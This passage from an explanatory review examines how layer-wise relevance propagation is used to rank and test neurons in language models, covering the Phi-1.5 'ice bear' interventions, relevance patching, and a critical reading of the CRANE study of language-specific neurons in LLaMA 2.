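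None of these experiments measures a hidden neuron's activation, so they support token maps of neurons only indirectly. The test suggested earlier for pixel maps would be easy to run on text, by removing the tokens marked in a neuron's map and recording the neuron's activation.

### Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

Other studies use relevance to find the units that matter for an output, without examining what drives those units. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this for attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step within a layer. It stopped the propagation at the layer of interest because the analysis required scores only for the heads.

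Achtibat and colleagues ranked neurons in Phi-1.5 by relevance for the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model completes with "Arctic". Neuron 3948 stood out among the relevant ones. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a layer 18 neuron that promotes words about sweets (neuron 5687), the model completed a similar prompt by placing ice bears in a candy store. Amplifying a neuron for dryness produced "desert" instead.

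These interventions show that the neurons can change the output in the expected direction. But the candy-store result combines two changes, so it doesn't show how much "Arctic" depended on neuron 3948. Strong amplification can also make a neuron affect the output for a text where it normally has no effect. Switching off only neuron 3948 and recording the probability of "Arctic" would be a better test of the neuron's relevance score.

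Activation patching tests such dependence more systematically. A researcher runs the model on two texts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and records the change in the output. Each component needs its own run, so researchers looking for circuits (groups of components that perform a task together) often estimate the changes with gradients instead. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradients in this estimate with LRP's propagation rules. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) cites the RelP paper, whose title describes the method as "faithful and efficient".

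The normalisation example shows why the replacement could help and why it can fail. With activations of (1, 7), the second output is 1.4. Changing the 7 to 1 gives an output of 1, so the true change is 0.4. The gradient predicts a change of only 0.024, because the output is nearly flat at that point. LRP avoids this vanishing gradient by holding the divisor at 5, but it then predicts a change of 1.2, which is three times too large. Its estimates still need checking against activation patching for the components that matter most.

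### Neurons for particular languages

Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP in *CRANE* to look for neurons that LLaMA 2 uses for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. They computed the relevance of each feed-forward neuron on many texts in each language and selected neurons by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few texts have extreme values. They then switched off the neurons selected for one language and tested the model in all three. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, next to the drop after switching off the same number of random neurons.

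| Neurons switched off | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Selected for Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random, same number as for English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random, same number as for Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

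Switching off the English or Vietnamese selection lowers scores far more than switching off random neurons, so both selections clearly contain neurons that matter. It is much less clear that these neurons are specific to one language. All three tests are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Before the intervention, the model scored 45.8 percent in English and 37.2 percent in Vietnamese. Switching off the "English" neurons removed about half of the English score above chance, but about three quarters of the Vietnamese score above chance.

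The Chinese selection failed, lowering the Chinese score less than the other two scores and less than random neurons did. It scored 0.078 on Le and Li's proposed measure of language specificity, while the random neurons scored 0.153. This contradicts their statement that CRANE beats random selection in every setting.

The best evidence comes from switching off neurons in the chat version of LLaMA 2 that had been selected in the original model. Switching off the neurons selected for Vietnamese lowered accuracy by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, but only 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. Another language model also rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The Vietnamese rating fell from 7.0 to 4.9 and the English rating barely changed, but the Chinese rating fell from 6.8 to 5.5.

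CRANE is also a weak test of relevance, because kurtosis doesn't depend on how large a neuron's relevance is. A neuron with a relevance of 9 on half the Vietnamese texts and 11 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. CRANE would rank the second neuron higher, although its average relevance is a thousand times smaller. LAPE, the activation-based method in the comparison, differs in both statistic and signal, so its weaker results don't show that activation is worse than relevance. A fairer comparison would apply kurtosis to both relevance and activation.

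### Larger and newer models

No published study seems to have tested token maps of individual neurons in the largest current models. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and the largest model in the single-cell comparison has about 2 billion parameters. LRP needs a model's weights and internal activations, so outside researchers can't apply it to models that companies offer only as an online service. Researchers are still adopting the AttnLRP rules for new purposes. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, uses them to score tokens in models that process both images and text. In the documentation for their LXT software, AttnLRP's developers suggest combining neuron relevances with activation maximisation to label neurons or sparse-autoencoder features.
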